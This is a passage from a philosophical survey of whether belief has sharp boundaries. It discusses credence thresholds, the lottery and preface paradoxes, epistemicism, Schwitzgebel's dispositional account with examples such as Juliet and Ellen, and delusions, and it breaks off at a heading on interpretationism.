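Letting the threshold vary with the stakes might also make it less arbitrary. Suppose that going to the bank on Saturday would save the woman £1 worth of trouble if it is open and cost her £9 worth if it is shut. The trip is worth making only if her credence that the bank is open is above 0.9. If a wasted trip would cost her £99, her credence has to be above 0.99. On the view that we believe whatever we are confident enough to act on, a woman with a credence of 0.95 believes the bank is open when she has £9 to lose but not when she has £99 to lose. But people often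 face several decisions that depend on the same fact, or none at all, and then it isn't clear which threshold applies. Moss also notes the complaint that a rational person shouldn't change her beliefs merely because her interests have changed.

### Lotteries and prefaces

Thresholds below 1 also lead to two well-known paradoxes. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Anyone who knows this has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, and so believes that it will. The same goes for every other ticket. By a principle called closure, someone who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". So this person believes that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because a bigger lottery would create the same problem, which only a threshold of 1 avoids.

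Dodd thinks that the credence-1 view gets this case right. Before the draw, people typically aren't willing to say flatly that a particular ticket will lose, and he takes this as a sign that they don't believe it. Henry Kyburg, who first stated the paradox, found it obvious that they do. But even if Dodd is right that people lack this belief, uncertainty may not be the reason. Buchak (2013) argues in *Belief, credence, and norms* that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence, so no formula can convert a rational person's credences into her beliefs. Perhaps we lack the belief that the ticket will lose because our only evidence is the odds. We would believe it if we read the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint more than one result in a thousand.

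The preface paradox is harder to deal with. In Keefe's version, an author called Annie has carefully researched every claim in her book and believes each of them, but writes in the preface that at least one is bound to be wrong. Suppose that the threshold is 0.9, that the book makes 300 claims, and that Annie has a credence of 0.99 in each, independently of the others. Then she believes all of them. Her credence that they are all true is

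0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so her credence that at least one is false is about 0.95, and she believes that too. Her 301 beliefs can't all be true.

With a threshold of 1, this couldn't happen. If Annie had a credence of 1 in each of the 300 claims, her credence that any given one was false would be 0, and her credence that at least one was false couldn't be more than the sum of those credences, which is also 0. But on the credence-1 view, Annie is consistent because she has none of the beliefs in question. Her credence in each claim is 0.99, so she doesn't believe any of the claims in her own book. Her credence that the book contains a mistake is 0.95, so she doesn't believe that either.

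Keefe would rather give up closure. She thinks we can safely combine a few of our beliefs but should be wary of combining many. Annie's case supports this view. Her credence in the conjunction of any ten of her claims is about 0.904, so she believes it, but adding an eleventh lowers her credence to about 0.895, which is too low for her to believe the conjunction. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, also thinks that on at least one important notion of belief, a person can rationally hold beliefs she knows are inconsistent.

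Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, distinguishes a weak reason for wanting consistent beliefs from a stronger one. The weak reason is that inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. He uses a game invented by Richard Foley to show why this isn't decisive. Nine of ten cups have a pea under them, and a player wins $1 for each correct guess and loses $1 for each wrong one. Guessing "pea" every time guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. A player who tries to pick out the empty cup has a one in ten chance of making $10 and otherwise makes $6, for an average of $6.40. So the best strategy is certain to include an error.

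The stronger reason concerns valid arguments. If rational people can believe the premises of a valid argument and deny its conclusion, we need some other explanation of why such arguments ever have force. Probability theory seems to supply one. A rational person's doubt about the conclusion is never greater than the sum of her doubts about the premises. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of two premises, she should have a credence of at least 0.98 in whatever follows from them. With 300 such premises, the rule no longer guarantees any credence above zero. This explanation fits how people treat long and short arguments, and it doesn't require them to be certain of anything.

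### Dodd's arguments

Dodd has further arguments that belief is certainty. In one, Watson believes that the murderer was either Smith or Jones, and thinks it probably wasn't Smith. He seems committed to thinking it was probably Jones. But if a credence of 0.9 is enough for belief, Watson could have credences of 0.46 that it was Smith, 0.46 that it was Jones and 0.08 that it was somebody else. He would then believe it was one of the two (0.92) and think it probably wasn't Smith (0.54), but he wouldn't think it was probably Jones (0.46). Dodd shows that the conclusion is sure to follow only if Watson is certain it was one of the two.

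Keefe thinks that whatever we say about closure will also deal with this argument. That seems right, since Watson's inference also fails because small doubts add up. Inferences like his usually work, and this one fails only because his credences are so close to 0.5.

Dodd also argues from the nature of representation. A map of Europe that shows Amsterdam east of Paris doesn't leave open the possibility that Amsterdam is west of Paris, although it does leave open where Melbourne is. Dodd thinks that anything people put forward as true, including a belief, likewise doesn't leave open the possibility that it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.999 does leave open that possibility, so on this view she doesn't have the belief. According to Dodd, this view explains why "It's raining, but possibly it isn't" sounds like a retraction.

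Keefe replies that "leaving open a possibility" means two different things in this argument. The map's content is incompatible with Amsterdam's being to the west of Paris, but someone could draw the same map to explore a hypothesis without being at all sure of it. Dodd can answer that he means only representations that people put forward as true. But people can put something forward as true without putting it forward as beyond question. If Dodd means representations put forward as beyond question, he hasn't given a reason to think that beliefs are like that.

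Dodd also points out that someone who believes something false is simply wrong, whereas someone with a credence of 0.999 in it can say she allowed for its being false. Keefe thinks this doesn't support the view that belief is certainty. If a credence of 0.999 is a judgement about how likely something is, then so is a credence of 1, and a person can be wrong to be that confident even when what she believes is true.

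### Certainty that comes and goes

If belief requires certainty, people seem to have almost no beliefs. Keefe is less sure about Bern than about London, so her credence that Bern is in Switzerland is below 1, and on this view she doesn't believe it. Some philosophers would accept this consequence and say that credences can explain everything people do. But we constantly attribute beliefs to people we know aren't certain, and Keefe asks how this practice could be so useful if most of the attributions were false. The view may also imply that people know and sincerely assert very little, since philosophers usually take knowledge and sincere assertion to require belief.

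Clarke tries to avoid this result by arguing that people's credences depend on their context. As Keefe explains his proposal, a person's credence in something is roughly the proportion of the possibilities she takes seriously in which it is true. In ordinary conversation, she ignores the possibility that she has misremembered her geography or been deceived. Bern is in Switzerland in all the remaining possibilities, so she has credence 1 that Bern is in Switzerland, and she believes it. When the stakes rise, or somebody mentions a possible deception, she takes more possibilities seriously, her credence falls below 1 and she loses the belief. So Clarke says in *Assertion, belief, and context* that the same state of mind may be a belief in one context but not in another.

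Dodd uses the same idea to answer an objection about betting. On the traditional account, someone with a credence of 1 in a proposition would think it fair to win nothing if it is true and pay any amount if it is false. Hardly anyone would accept such a bet about Bern. Dodd replies that offering people the bet makes them think of ways they could be wrong, which lowers the credence we were trying to measure.

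Dodd treats comparisons the same way. He believes that he is human and that smoking causes lung cancer, and he is sometimes more confident of the first. But he denies that he can be more confident of one while believing both. When he compares them, he thinks of possible errors in the medical studies and temporarily stops believing that smoking causes lung cancer. This is hard to accept. An epidemiologist who reflects that she is slightly surer that she is human than that her findings are correct does not seem to stop believing her findings.

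If belief is certainty, the standard theory of updating also implies that nothing a person had thought possible could rationally make her give up a belief. On that theory, when a rational person learns some evidence e, her new credence in p is her earlier credence in p given e. If her credence in p was 1, her credence in p given e was also 1 for any e to which she gave a credence above 0. Dodd responds by denying that rational people always update in this way. Clarke gives each person a second, global set of credences, which also covers the possibilities she is ignoring and governs what happens when the context changes.

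Keefe thinks these global credences are better candidates for what we mean by confidence. Someone can be less confident about Bern than about London while she isn't thinking about deception, because she is aware, in some sense, that a sceptic could make her doubt that Bern is in Switzerland. But her global credence about Bern is less than 1. If that is her real credence, and belief requires certainty, she doesn't believe that Bern is in Switzerland.

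Keefe also asks which possibilities a person takes seriously. They can't be just the ones she is consciously thinking about, because there are very few of those at any moment. They must include some that she has in mind only implicitly, meaning that she would recognise them if asked. But asking may change the context, and possibilities range gradually from ones that are almost on her mind to ones that would never have occurred to her. So "taken seriously" is itself vague, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses Clarke's view to defend determinacy. It may be indeterminate whether the bank customer takes seriously the possibility that the opening hours changed last month. If so, it is indeterminate whether her credence is 1, and therefore whether she believes that the bank opens on Saturdays.

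Confidence also doesn't always depend on how many possibilities people take seriously. Keefe observes that an optimist and a pessimist may recognise the same unlikely way for things to go wrong, but only the pessimist dwells on it. Thinking through everything that could go wrong can even make someone more confident, because she sees how far-fetched each possibility is.

Clarke also applies the idea of changing contexts to the preface paradox. He imagines an author, Jennifer, lecturing on her history book to an audience that includes a Professor Socrates. Socrates tells her that by making so many claims she has in effect claimed to have made no errors, which is arrogant. Clarke thinks Jennifer can reasonably reply that she stands by each claim but never said they were all correct. He concludes that her beliefs are consistent, because the preface and the rest of the book belong to different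 contexts. Keefe objects that a careful author considers, rather than ignores, the ways her claims might be false while she is writing them. She becomes confident enough to include each claim by arguing against those possibilities. The preface expresses, in general terms, doubts she already had.

### Speaking loosely about belief

Moss suggests a different way to reconcile the two sides. Saying "It's three o'clock" at 2:58 is acceptable at a party but not when someone is timing a rocket launch. She thinks that "Smith believes that Jones smokes" is loose in the same way, and conveys that Smith is close enough to certain for the purposes at hand. This would explain why "I believe it will rain this afternoon, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, while the same sentence with "fully believe" sounds contradictory. The word "fully" imposes a stricter standard, much as "exactly" does when people tell the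 time. So on her account, the claim that belief requires certainty is true in some contexts and false in others.

Moss mentions that someone could instead hold that "believes" strictly means "is certain", and that ordinary attributions convey that a person is close to certain. This version would suit a defender of the Determinacy View better. It also answers Keefe's question about usefulness, since "It's three o'clock" is useful even when it is two minutes off. The strict question of whether Smith believes something would then have a determinate answer, but the answer would nearly always be "no". People who ask what Smith believes usually want to know instead whether he is close enough to certain, and Moss argues that no simple rule determines what counts as close enough, even in a given context.

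Defenders of the view that belief is certainty disagree about how far they have to depart from the everyday use of "believe". Moss quotes Greco as conceding that his conception of belief can't be closely tied to that use. In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke argues against Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, who think the everyday word refers to a much weaker state than epistemologists usually suppose.

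### The last stage of belief

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson in *Vagueness* (1994) and Roy Sorensen in *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), can accept that people have their ordinary beliefs, because the hidden boundary of "believes" could be well below certainty.

Their main argument uses a series of tiny steps like the one in the bank example. Number the 491 stages from 0 to 490, and write B(n) for "she believes at stage n that the bank opens on Saturdays". Then:

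1. B(0), because her credence is 0.99.
2. Not-B(490), because her credence is 0.5.
3. Suppose that there is no stage n at which B(n) is true and B(n+1) isn't.
4. Then for every stage n before the last, if B(n), then B(n+1).
5. Applying this 490 times, starting from B(0), gives B(490), which contradicts line 2.

So the supposition in line 3 is false, and in classical logic it follows that she believes the proposition at some stage but not at the next. Because her confidence only falls and the stakes stay the same, this presumably happens only once.

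The argument's only assumptions about belief concern the two ends of the series. Rejecting it requires denying one of these assumptions or giving up some classical logic. Supervaluationists accept the conclusion that there is a last stage, but say that no particular stage is determinately the last. Epistemicists hold that if there is a last stage, there is a fact about which one it is.

We can imagine a similar series in which Juliet's biased reactions disappear one at a time until she is a wholehearted egalitarian, or one in which Mrs T loses one piece of knowledge after another. If the argument works for the bank customer, it works for them too. This gives epistemicism an advantage over the view that belief is certainty, which doesn't determine what credence to assign to Juliet when her arguments suggest one and her expectations suggest another. An epistemicist can allow that the boundary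 depends on memory, understanding and habit as well as confidence.

### Why nobody could find the boundary

Suppose the last stage of belief is the one at which the woman's credence is 0.862, and a philosopher happens to guess this. Williamson would say that the philosopher still doesn't know it, because knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone doesn't know something if she could easily have been wrong about it in a situation she couldn't have told apart from her own. What "believes" means depends on how English speakers use it. If some of them had been slightly more cautious, its meaning would have been slightly different, and the boundary might have been at 0.863. The philosopher wouldn't have noticed the difference, so she would have made the same guess and been wrong. The woman is no better placed, because even if she could tell by introspection exactly how confident she was, she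 couldn't tell from that where the word's boundary was.

This explains why we would be ignorant of the boundary if there were one, but it isn't evidence that there is one. We still need to know what could put the boundary at 0.862. English speakers readily say that the woman believes the bank is open when her credence is 0.99, deny it at 0.5 and hesitate at 0.85. It is hard to see how these habits could determine an exact number. Williamson answers that the overall pattern of use can fix a word's meaning in a way too complicated for us to trace. That is possible, since a fact can depend on other facts even if we have no formula connecting them. But we would have to accept that our use of "believes" settles whether she believes the bank is open at 0.85, even though we hesitate to say whether she does.

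Psychology might provide a better candidate. Perhaps at some point people stop weighing a question and start treating one answer as settled, and "believes" refers to that change, just as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. The boundary would then depend on how minds work, so it would matter more. But the change might be gradual, and even if it is sharp, psychologists might be able to discover it, in which case it wouldn't be the unknowable boundary that epistemicists describe.

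Sorensen explains our ignorance differently. He thinks that in a borderline case, one answer is true although nothing makes it true, so no investigation could lead us to it. His version fits the Determinacy View less well than Williamson's, because in such a case the facts about the woman wouldn't make either answer the right one. (Some epistemicists also use "definitely" to mean something like "knowably", and in that sense they would deny that every attribution is definitely true or definitely false. They would still say that every attribution is true or false.)

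Even on Williamson's version, the fact about what the woman believes explains very little. At 0.862 and at 0.861, she says the same things, makes the same trips and would phone the bank in the same circumstances. If other people had used the word "believe" slightly more cautiously, she might not have counted as believing that the bank opens on Saturdays, though everything else about her would have been the same. This makes it hard to see what we would be missing if there were no boundary, though it doesn't show that there isn't one.

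A defender could combine the two views by saying that belief is credence 1 and that "taken seriously" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. This would protect Clarke's proposal from Keefe's charge of vagueness. But the main reason for identifying belief with certainty was to avoid a boundary that nobody could justify. Anyone who accepts such a boundary for "taken seriously" could equally accept one at a credence of 0.862, which would let people believe things they aren't certain of.

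## The view that belief is a pattern of dispositions with borderline cases

A hidden boundary at a credence of 0.862 would make no difference to anything the bank customer says, does or feels. Dispositionalists think that what she is prone to say, do and feel is all there is to her believing or not believing that the bank opens on Saturdays. On their view, if a complete description of these tendencies doesn't settle whether she believes it, then it is indeterminate whether she does.

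### The stereotype of a believer

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water, even if nobody ever does. Schwitzgebel combines this idea with that of a stereotype, a cluster of properties we tend to associate with something. The stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, though a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. A stereotype can also consist of dispositions. We expect a hot-tempered person to get angry at small provocations and to take a long time to cool off after a fight, and to be hot-tempered is just to fit this description well enough. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is likewise just fitting a stereotype made up of dispositions well enough.

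We associate several kinds of dispositions with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer or offering a beer to a thirsty guest. Others are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge. Others are cognitive, meaning dispositions to enter further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

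The phenomenal dispositions distinguish this account from behaviourism, which defines mental states by outward behaviour alone. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures who have opinions about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. A behaviourist would have to deny that they have any opinions. Schwitzgebel can say that they do, because they have the experiences and draw the conclusions that go with such opinions, and their incapacity explains why they never act.

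Nobody could write out the whole stereotype for a belief, but we can extend it as needed. Even if no one has ever believed that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, we know roughly what to expect of someone who does. A person with all the dispositions in the stereotype has the belief, and a person with none of them doesn't. For anyone in between, attributing the belief is more accurate the more of the dispositions they have and the more central those dispositions are. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even sincere agreement isn't enough, because people sometimes sincerely agree with things they don't understand, as Mrs T did in her last weeks.

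### Excuses

Suppose Joe is so stingy with his beer that he tells a guest he has none. He still believes there is beer in the fridge, because the dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal. Similarly, traffic in Los Angeles slows down around five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has closed the roads. A wish to deceive excuses Joe, as would a blackout or a misunderstanding of the question. If he denies having any beer and none of these excuses applies, we naturally conclude that he doesn't realise it is there.

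Schwitzgebel considers a test for telling excuses from real mismatches. An excused failure is confined to certain circumstances, so once the guest has gone, stingy Joe will think about his beer and get it. An unexcused failure suggests that he will depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that this amounts to a rule, because it only restates the conditions under which we excuse exceptions to any generalisation. It is also hard to say whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge if he knows it is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer.

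Excuses also help with Moore and Botterill's example of Socrates and the hemlock. A dispositionalist can reply that Socrates drank because of his reasons for accepting his death sentence, and that he would still have told a friend what was in the cup. This reply refers to Socrates' other beliefs and desires, which would be circular if the aim were to define all mental states in non-mental terms. But Schwitzgebel is only trying to say when a person has a particular belief.

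### When the match is partial

Ellen, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, studied Spanish for four years at school. She agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. She would reject the rule if she thought of a word like that, but such a word usually doesn't come to mind. Saying that she believes the rule helps predict which side she would take in a debate, but it is misleading about whether she will make mistakes in conversation. The most careful description lists her dispositions without saying whether she believes the rule.

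Schwitzgebel points out that we already treat personality traits this way. Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. It might be reasonable for a business partner to call her honest and for a man she has just met online not to. If someone knew exactly when Villia would lie and still asked whether she was really honest, we would have nothing more to tell them. Schwitzgebel says the same about people like Ellen: "Once all the relevant dispositions have been made clear, the case is closed."

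The argument against the Determinacy View is roughly this:

1. To believe p is to match the stereotype for believing p well enough.
2. Some people match it only in part.
3. In some of these cases, nothing settles whether the match is good enough.
4. So in some cases it is indeterminate whether a person believes p.

Dispositionalism is only the first premise of the argument against the Determinacy View, and doesn't refute the view by itself. An epistemicist could accept dispositionalism and still say that "believes" has a sharp boundary somewhere among the possible patterns of dispositions, and that Ellen is on one side of it. Schwitzgebel says only that it seems plausible that there is no such boundary. But an epistemicist who accepts dispositionalism can defend the Determinacy View only by appeal to a hidden fact about the word "believes", not to something hidden in Ellen's mind.

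A defender could also count everyone in between as not believing, so that Ellen determinately doesn't believe the rule. Schwitzgebel allows this for readers who want to keep a logic with only two truth values. But he notes that the same difficulty comes up again, since there will presumably be cases between fully believing and being in between.

### Why inner workings might not matter

A representationalist will say that we have yet to find out how Ellen's mind produces this mixture. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel accepts that this is worth investigating but denies that it bears on what she believes. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface. Behaviourists count only behaviour as part of the surface. Schwitzgebel also counts experiences and inferences, but not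 brain states or the mind's low-level organisation.

He asks us to imagine an alien whose mind works as differently from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anybody who wears them. Most of us would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Now imagine someone whose mind is organised just like ours but who has none of these tendencies, and no excuse for lacking them. We wouldn't say this person has that belief, whatever we found inside their head.

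Schwitzgebel also argues from what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose we reserved it for people with our inner architecture and used "schmelief" for people with the same dispositions but a different architecture. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them needs to know what they have in common, so we would want a third word, such as "lululieve", that covered both. We would use this word for nearly every ordinary purpose, especially with new acquaintances, whose inner architecture we don't know. Schwitzgebel concludes that this is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

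The argument gives better support to a claim about what we should mean by "believe" than to one about what we do mean. We could find "lululieve" more useful even if our present word commits us to something about what is inside people. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks it does, and that people ordinarily take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause what we do. Schwitzgebel grants that people sometimes think of beliefs this way, but says they also think of them superficially. He adds that saying someone acted "because" she believed something doesn't commit us to an inner cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

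Schwitzgebel is relaxed about this because he doesn't think there is a deeper question about what belief really is. He compares asking such a question to insisting that an ace is really the highest card, whatever the game. So his claim that no further fact remains is partly a recommendation about how to use the word "belief". Psychologists with other purposes might reasonably use it differently, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think they should.

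The example of Trina and Jordan also doesn't show that there are borderline cases, since both match the stereotype completely. But it is indirectly relevant to such cases, because if architecture doesn't matter when someone matches the whole stereotype, it is hard to see why it should decide whether someone who matches only part of it has the belief.

### More than one dimension

Keefe also thinks that belief has borderline cases, but she doesn't base this on dispositionalism. In the simplest version of her view, confidence alone determines whether a state is a belief, just as height alone determines whether a person is tall, and the threshold is vague. She thinks this version is too simple. There may be more than one scale of confidence, since Zardini, for example, distinguishes how strongly someone expects something from how strongly they believe it. Beliefs also guide action, serve as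 premises in reasoning and involve a felt commitment, and a state could have some of these features without the others.

She compares believing to being a heap. Twenty grains in a neat pile and a thousand grains spread thinly over a table might both be borderline heaps, but it makes little sense to ask which is closer to being a heap. Similarly, two people can be borderline believers for different reasons, and neither need be closer to believing than the other. So a sharp boundary for "believes" couldn't be a point on a single scale, and would have to settle, for example, exactly how much confident action makes up for a given amount of hesitation in speech.

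Forgetting is one case that doesn't fit the scale of confidence. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily. Later it took effort and he sometimes failed, and eventually he needed a prompt. He expected that he would later only be able to pick it out from a list, and that in ten years he would have forgotten it completely. Along the way, he might be very confident of the number with one prompt and have no idea with another, so his confidence doesn't fall smoothly.

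Konstantin's surname is a similar case. A dispositionalist can describe what the man still recalls and recognises without finding out whether a memory trace survives or saying when the belief ends. If psychologists found that the trace disappeared at a particular instant, they would have explained why he stopped recognising the name, but they wouldn't have shown that he fully had the belief until then.

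Keefe considers some of Schwitzgebel's examples more controversial than others. But her view and the case against the Determinacy View both require only that some beliefs are borderline, so rejecting a few of the examples wouldn't undermine either.

### Juliet again

On this account, Juliet is in between believing and not believing in equality because she has some of the central dispositions of a believer and lacks others. Schwitzgebel defends this description against the four determinate verdicts on cases like hers.

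Gendler thinks that beliefs respond to evidence, and she uses "alief" for the automatic reactions that don't. On her view, a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air believes that it will hold him but has an alief that it won't. Schwitzgebel agrees that this man believes the floor is safe, because his trembling is a narrow and arguably excused departure from the stereotype. But Juliet's departures are broad and include judgements, such as those about which applicants are the most capable. Schwitzgebel also doubts that automatic reactions and responses to evidence are so separate. Someone who starts parking in a new place may begin to turn the right way out of the office without thinking, and many liberals would be slow to give up Juliet's considered view even given good evidence against it. Gendler could reply that responsiveness to evidence comes in degrees, but then the difference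 between belief and alief would also be a matter of degree.

Schwitzgebel is more tempted by Hunter's verdict that Juliet believes what her conduct shows. If he had to choose, he would say that she has the racist belief, since it fits most of her daily life. But that answer leaves out what she concludes when she thinks the question through. Anyone who sincerely rejects a claim lacks at least one important disposition in the stereotype for believing it.

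Gertler says that Juliet believes both. Schwitzgebel replies that the dispositions typical of believing p conflict with those typical of believing not-p, so nobody can match both stereotypes well. He admits that this risks begging the question. A representationalist can say that Juliet has two representations in separate stores, but Schwitzgebel points out that the early visual system contains representations that nobody believes, so a representation must be integrated into the rest of a person's thinking to count as a belief. If two conflicting representations are each only partly integrated, that looks like another in-between case.

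He also has a practical reason for not simply saying that Juliet believes in equality. If believing in equality required only sincere judgement, people could too easily congratulate themselves on having no racist attitudes. He uses himself as an example. He says he values his family above his work, but he leaves home early, comes back late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. Asked whether he really believes that family matters more, he answers "kind of". The worry about complacency is reasonable, but we can share it without accepting his view of belief. We could equally say that Juliet believes in equality but fails to live by it, and that the failure matters more than the belief.

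In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ben reads that the bridge on his route to work is closed for a month, but drives towards it on each of the next two mornings. His wife might well tell him, "You know the bridge is closed." Schwitzgebel thinks that Ben does know this but doesn't determinately believe it, on the grounds that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. Most epistemologists think that nobody can know something without believing it, so this is a problem for his view. He could avoid it by denying that Ben knows the bridge is closed while he is driving towards it, which is also somewhat plausible, since Ben would say that he forgot.

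### Rowbottom's objections

Rowbottom has no objection in principle to in-between belief but denies that Schwitzgebel's original examples establish it. Roshini, a teacher, always lists the prime numbers correctly but sometimes gives her class a definition that counts 1 as prime. Rowbottom says she simply has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people do. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a God and equally sure elsewhere that there isn't. Rowbottom objects that these are feelings, and quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted".

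His diagnosis of Roshini assumes that she determinately believes the definition. But whether she does is part of what is in dispute, since she would correct the definition as soon as someone pressed her. Ramsey's remark is a good reason not to identify belief with a constant feeling of conviction. But the stereotype also includes how someone would feel if she learned she was wrong, and people are astonished when things they take for granted turn out to be false.

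Rowbottom also argues that degrees of belief can capture these cases, because a person's degree of belief in p depends on her background information. Write D(p, B) for her degree of belief in p given background B. She can consistently have

D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1

at the same time. When her situation changes which background is relevant, she will change what she says without having revised her opinions. This fits Ellen well. Her confidence in the rule is high given the nouns that usually come to mind, and zero once she has remembered "anarquista".

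It fits Juliet less well. Schwitzgebel imagines her marking a black student's essay on intellectual equality, undervaluing the essay while agreeing with its conclusion. Both tendencies are at work at once, so a change in her information can't explain the conflict. He also asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Unlike saying whether someone is jogging, saying what she believes doesn't require knowing what she is doing at the moment.

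In any case, Rowbottom's proposal wouldn't rescue the Determinacy View. A list of Juliet's degrees of belief against different backgrounds is another way of describing a pattern. To answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether she has the belief, we would need to know which background counts and how high the degree has to be.

Rowbottom's two further objections concern the idea of matching a stereotype. Gilbert Ryle, whose work inspired Schwitzgebel's account, said that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will skate warily, shudder and warn other people. Rowbottom imagines a nasty prankster who skates warily and shudders but warns nobody, because he would love to see someone fall in. The prankster has only some of the dispositions, yet he fully believes that the ice is thin. Rowbottom accepts that Schwitzgebel's discussion of excuses deals with this problem. The test Schwitzgebel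 considered gives us some independent evidence that malice is an excuse here, since the prankster departs from the stereotype only where other people's safety is concerned. This partly answers the suspicion that we count malice as an excuse only because we have already decided what he believes.

The remaining objection is that we can't measure what proportion of a belief's dispositions someone has if the list of them never ends. Schwitzgebel talks of proportions only "roughly speaking", and he gives central dispositions more weight. We can judge that one person is more honest than another without counting the occasions on which each might lie. Still, Rowbottom is right that matching a stereotype has no exact measure. That makes the account less precise than a theory of credences, but it also makes it harder to see what could set a sharp boundary between believing and not believing.

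### Do people believe their delusions?

People with the Capgras delusion say that someone close to them, often a spouse, has been replaced by an imposter. Gregory Currie thinks that they only imagine this and mistake the imagining for a belief. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie use Schwitzgebel's account to argue that they do believe it, since we can explain why they don't always act like believers. Tumulty (2011) argues in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* that the account doesn't support this conclusion.

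She distinguishes excuses from other explanations. If I am planning your surprise party, your presence excuses my not saying how well the planning is going, because I still have the disposition to say so. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may have lost the disposition to voice his beliefs altogether. In that case, the vow explains why he lacks the disposition but is not an excuse. Fear of being sent to a psychiatric hospital might excuse a man with Capgras from pressing the police to look for his wife. A general loss of motivation is less likely to be an excuse. In schizophrenia, it sometimes results from difficulty in keeping a thought in mind or seeing why it matters. If that is why the man with Capgras does nothing, he may lack other dispositions that believing his wife was missing would involve, such as fearing for her.

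Tumulty cites a 1993 study by Buchanan and colleagues, in which an interviewer presented 79 deluded people with something that seemed to contradict their delusion. Fifty-four ignored it and 20 changed how convinced they were. Tumulty would expect a believer to explain the contradiction away in terms that fitted the delusion, but only one person did. This test seems too strict, because ordinary believers also ignore awkward questions. Other evidence is more informative. In two studies of Capgras, 30% of the patients had friendly feelings towards the supposed imposter, and one man was grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute. But 96 of 100 people with persecutory delusions said they had done something to protect themselves in the past month.

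Tumulty argues that calling delusions in-between beliefs wouldn't help Bayne and Pacherie, because in-between belief isn't a kind of belief. Schwitzgebel lets speakers describe someone who is in between however suits their purposes, and for some purposes "imagines" might be a better word than "believes."

She then argues that these attributions can gain weight from the norms of folk psychology, the everyday understanding people use to explain and predict one another. If someone says there is a drought while looking for their rain boots to go jump in puddles, we expect an explanation. Sometimes a missing disposition is unimportant by these norms, and then attributing the belief anyway can be correct, not just convenient. But many deluded people lack dispositions that are important by these norms, so by that standard they don't believe their delusions. We may still say that they do, because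 we know they are ill and no longer expect them to be consistent, so we apply a lower standard.

A dispositionalist can accept all of this without giving a single verdict on every delusion. A man who takes precautions against his persecutors may match the stereotype quite well, while the man who was grateful to his wife doesn't. Tumulty's argument matters more for what determines which dispositions are important. If each speaker decides, attributions in mixed cases are only more or less convenient. If shared norms determine it, some cases that look mixed will have a definite answer. That would leave fewer indeterminate cases, but probably still some, because everyday norms don't settle how to weigh every combination of dispositions a person might have.

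### Mixed believers and mixed extraverts

These norms also create a difficulty for the comparison with personality. Someone who is outgoing in some ways and shy in others hasn't made a mistake, but someone who is disposed to treat the Earth as the third planet from the Sun on some days and as the fourth on others has. Anyone who compares beliefs to personality traits therefore has to explain why a mixture of dispositions is usually a fault only in beliefs.

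Schwitzgebel has acknowledged this difficulty and offered two answers, though he wasn't sure they were enough. First, belief and temperament differ less than they seem to. A person who longed to go to parties only when the wall beside her was beige would seem odd, and would keep accepting invitations she regretted. And some in-between believers are perfectly rational, such as people who are fairly but not completely confident of something. Second, beliefs are useful for guiding what we do because they change with the evidence and otherwise stay stable. Wildly fragmented dispositions can't guide us in this way, but a mixed temperament usually causes no such problem.

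In his earlier account, Schwitzgebel suggests that in-between cases seem irrational roughly to the extent that simple reflection would correct them. Ellen could correct herself by thinking of a few more nouns. Even long reflection may not bring back a forgotten surname, and we don't call people irrational for forgetting one. Juliet is harder to classify, because she has already reflected and her expectations haven't changed.

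Juliet's students can object that she expects less of them than her own arguments imply she should, whether we call her expectations or the conclusion of her arguments her belief. So we can criticise her even if there is no fact about what she believes, although a defender of determinacy might say that we couldn't criticise her beliefs without such a fact.

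## The view that belief depends on interpretation

For Schwitzgebel, it is indeterminate whether Juliet believes in equality because she only partly fits the stereotype of someone who does. Interpretationists hold that "to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing", as Curry (2020) puts it in *Interpretivism and norms*. On this view, belief can be indeterminate even when no one is a borderline case. If two complete accounts of what a woman believes and wants fit everything about her equally well, she may plainly believe p on one and plainly not believe it on the other, with nothing to settle which account is right.

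### From translation to belief

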